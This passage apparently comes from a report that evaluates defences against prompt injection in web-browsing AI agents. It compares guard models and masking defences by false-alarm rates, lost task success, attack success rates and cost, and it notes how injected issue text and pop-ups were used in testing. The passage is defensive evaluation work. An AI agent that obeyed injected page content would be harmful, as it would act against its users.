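A guard checks every step, so its mistakes add up over a long task, as those of a step-by-step judge do. If it raises a false alarm on a share f of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, then:

Chance of at least one false alarm in n steps = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Cao and colleagues ran the guards on 7,605 ordinary WebArena steps taken by an agent with GPT-4o. Applying the formula to their rates gives the third column:

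| Guard | False alarms per step | Chance of at least one in 20 steps | Measured loss of task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 0.25% | 4.9% | 0.25 points |
| WARD, 0.8 billion | 0.26% | 5.1% | 0.37 points |
| WebAgentGuard, 4 billion | 7.17% | 77.4% | 5.91 points |
| WebAgentGuard, 8 billion | 13.12% | 94.0% | 7.88 points |

A guard with a false-alarm rate of 7% per page would interrupt about three-quarters of 20-step tasks if its errors were independent. The real share is probably somewhat lower, because a guard that flags a site's banner on one page may flag it on every page, which concentrates the alarms in fewer tasks. The user can then deal with them all at once. Chen and colleagues found that letting the user approve a harmless page the first time the guard flagged it recovered part of the lost task success.

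The last column looks mild by comparison because the agent is weak. A false alarm can prevent a success only if the agent would have completed the task, and GPT-4o fails most WebArena tasks. These tasks averaged about nine and a half steps, so the larger WebAgentGuard would interrupt about 74% of them if its errors were independent. If every alarm ended the task, an agent that normally completed 80% of tasks would see its success rate fall by about 59 percentage points. The same calculation for the larger version of WARD gives a fall of about two points. Testers should therefore measure false alarms on the agent they plan to use, because false alarms can prevent more successes when the agent is better.

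Even with WARD's low false-alarm rate, most of its alarms on the open web would be false. Khodayari and Acharya found about one injected page in 100,000, and at that rate WARD would raise about 250 false alarms for every real one. A user who has approved 250 harmless pages in a row may well approve the next one without reading it. The ratio of real to false alarms should be higher on pages full of strangers' comments.

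### Where each defence put the cost

Here is what the developers and Cao and colleagues measured, with each change relative to an undefended agent in the same study:

| Defence | Task success without attacks | Attack success with the defence | Running cost and time | Preparation for each site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | About the same on custom sites | 0% on 12 goals | 1.05 to 1.84 times the median cost | 15 to 30 labelling rules |
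| Secure-CUA | 1.57 points lower | Not tested | 1.1 times the tokens, 3 times the time | 18 to 123 labelling rules |
| CaMeL-CUA | 41.95 points lower | One attack, 4 of 5 runs | Half the tokens, 2.9 times the time | None |
| Prismata | 3.3 points lower | 0.7% | 1.5 times the cost | None |
| WebAgentGuard, 8 billion | 7.88 points lower | 0% to 1.7% | No delay if faster than the agent | None |
| WARD, 2 billion | 0.25 points lower | 0% on VPI-Bench | No delay if faster than the agent | None |

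Defences reduced task success most when the agent had to plan without seeing the site. UCM and Secure-CUA show the agent the layout and hide only what strangers wrote, and with either one the agent succeeded nearly as often as it did undefended. Prismata and the older guards reduced success more than these two because they sometimes removed or blocked things the task needed.

The two masking defences shift some of the work to whoever writes the rules. Secure-CUA needed 18 rules for the forum, 66 for GitLab and 123 for the shop administration site, and someone has to check them whenever a site changes. When UCM's developers had a model write the rules for GitLab, 19% of the kinds of element marked for hiding by either the model or a person were marked by the model alone. Masking too much is safer than masking too little, but the agent then has to ask more questions, and the developers didn't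 measure how this would affect its cost or success.

Prismata avoids this preparation, but its labels add to the cost of browsing. The guards' developers paid for training once, and the trained guards can be used on every site. A company whose agent uses the same three sites every day could reasonably prefer to write rules, while an agent that follows search results to unfamiliar sites needs a defence that works without rules.

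We can't rank the defences by the attack success rates in the table. UCM was tested against attacks in the text of GitLab issues, Prismata against pop-ups, and the guards against several other collections of attacks. An attack on Prismata counted as successful if the agent clicked the pop-up, while other tests required more. The agents also used different models, some of which would have resisted many of the attacks without a defence.

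We can't compare their raw task success either. Secure-CUA's 53.55% and Prismata's 26.6% both come from WebArena, but the two studies used different models and selections of tasks. Changes from each study's own undefended agent are safer to compare, but only roughly, because a weak agent has fewer successes to lose. The running costs are in different units. UCM reports a ratio of median prices, Secure-CUA counts tokens, and Prismata gives a simulated bill for 20 tasks. Comparisons within one study are more direct. Secure-CUA and CaMeL-CUA attempted the same tasks, though with different planning models, and WARD and WebAgentGuard checked the same 7,605 WebArena steps.
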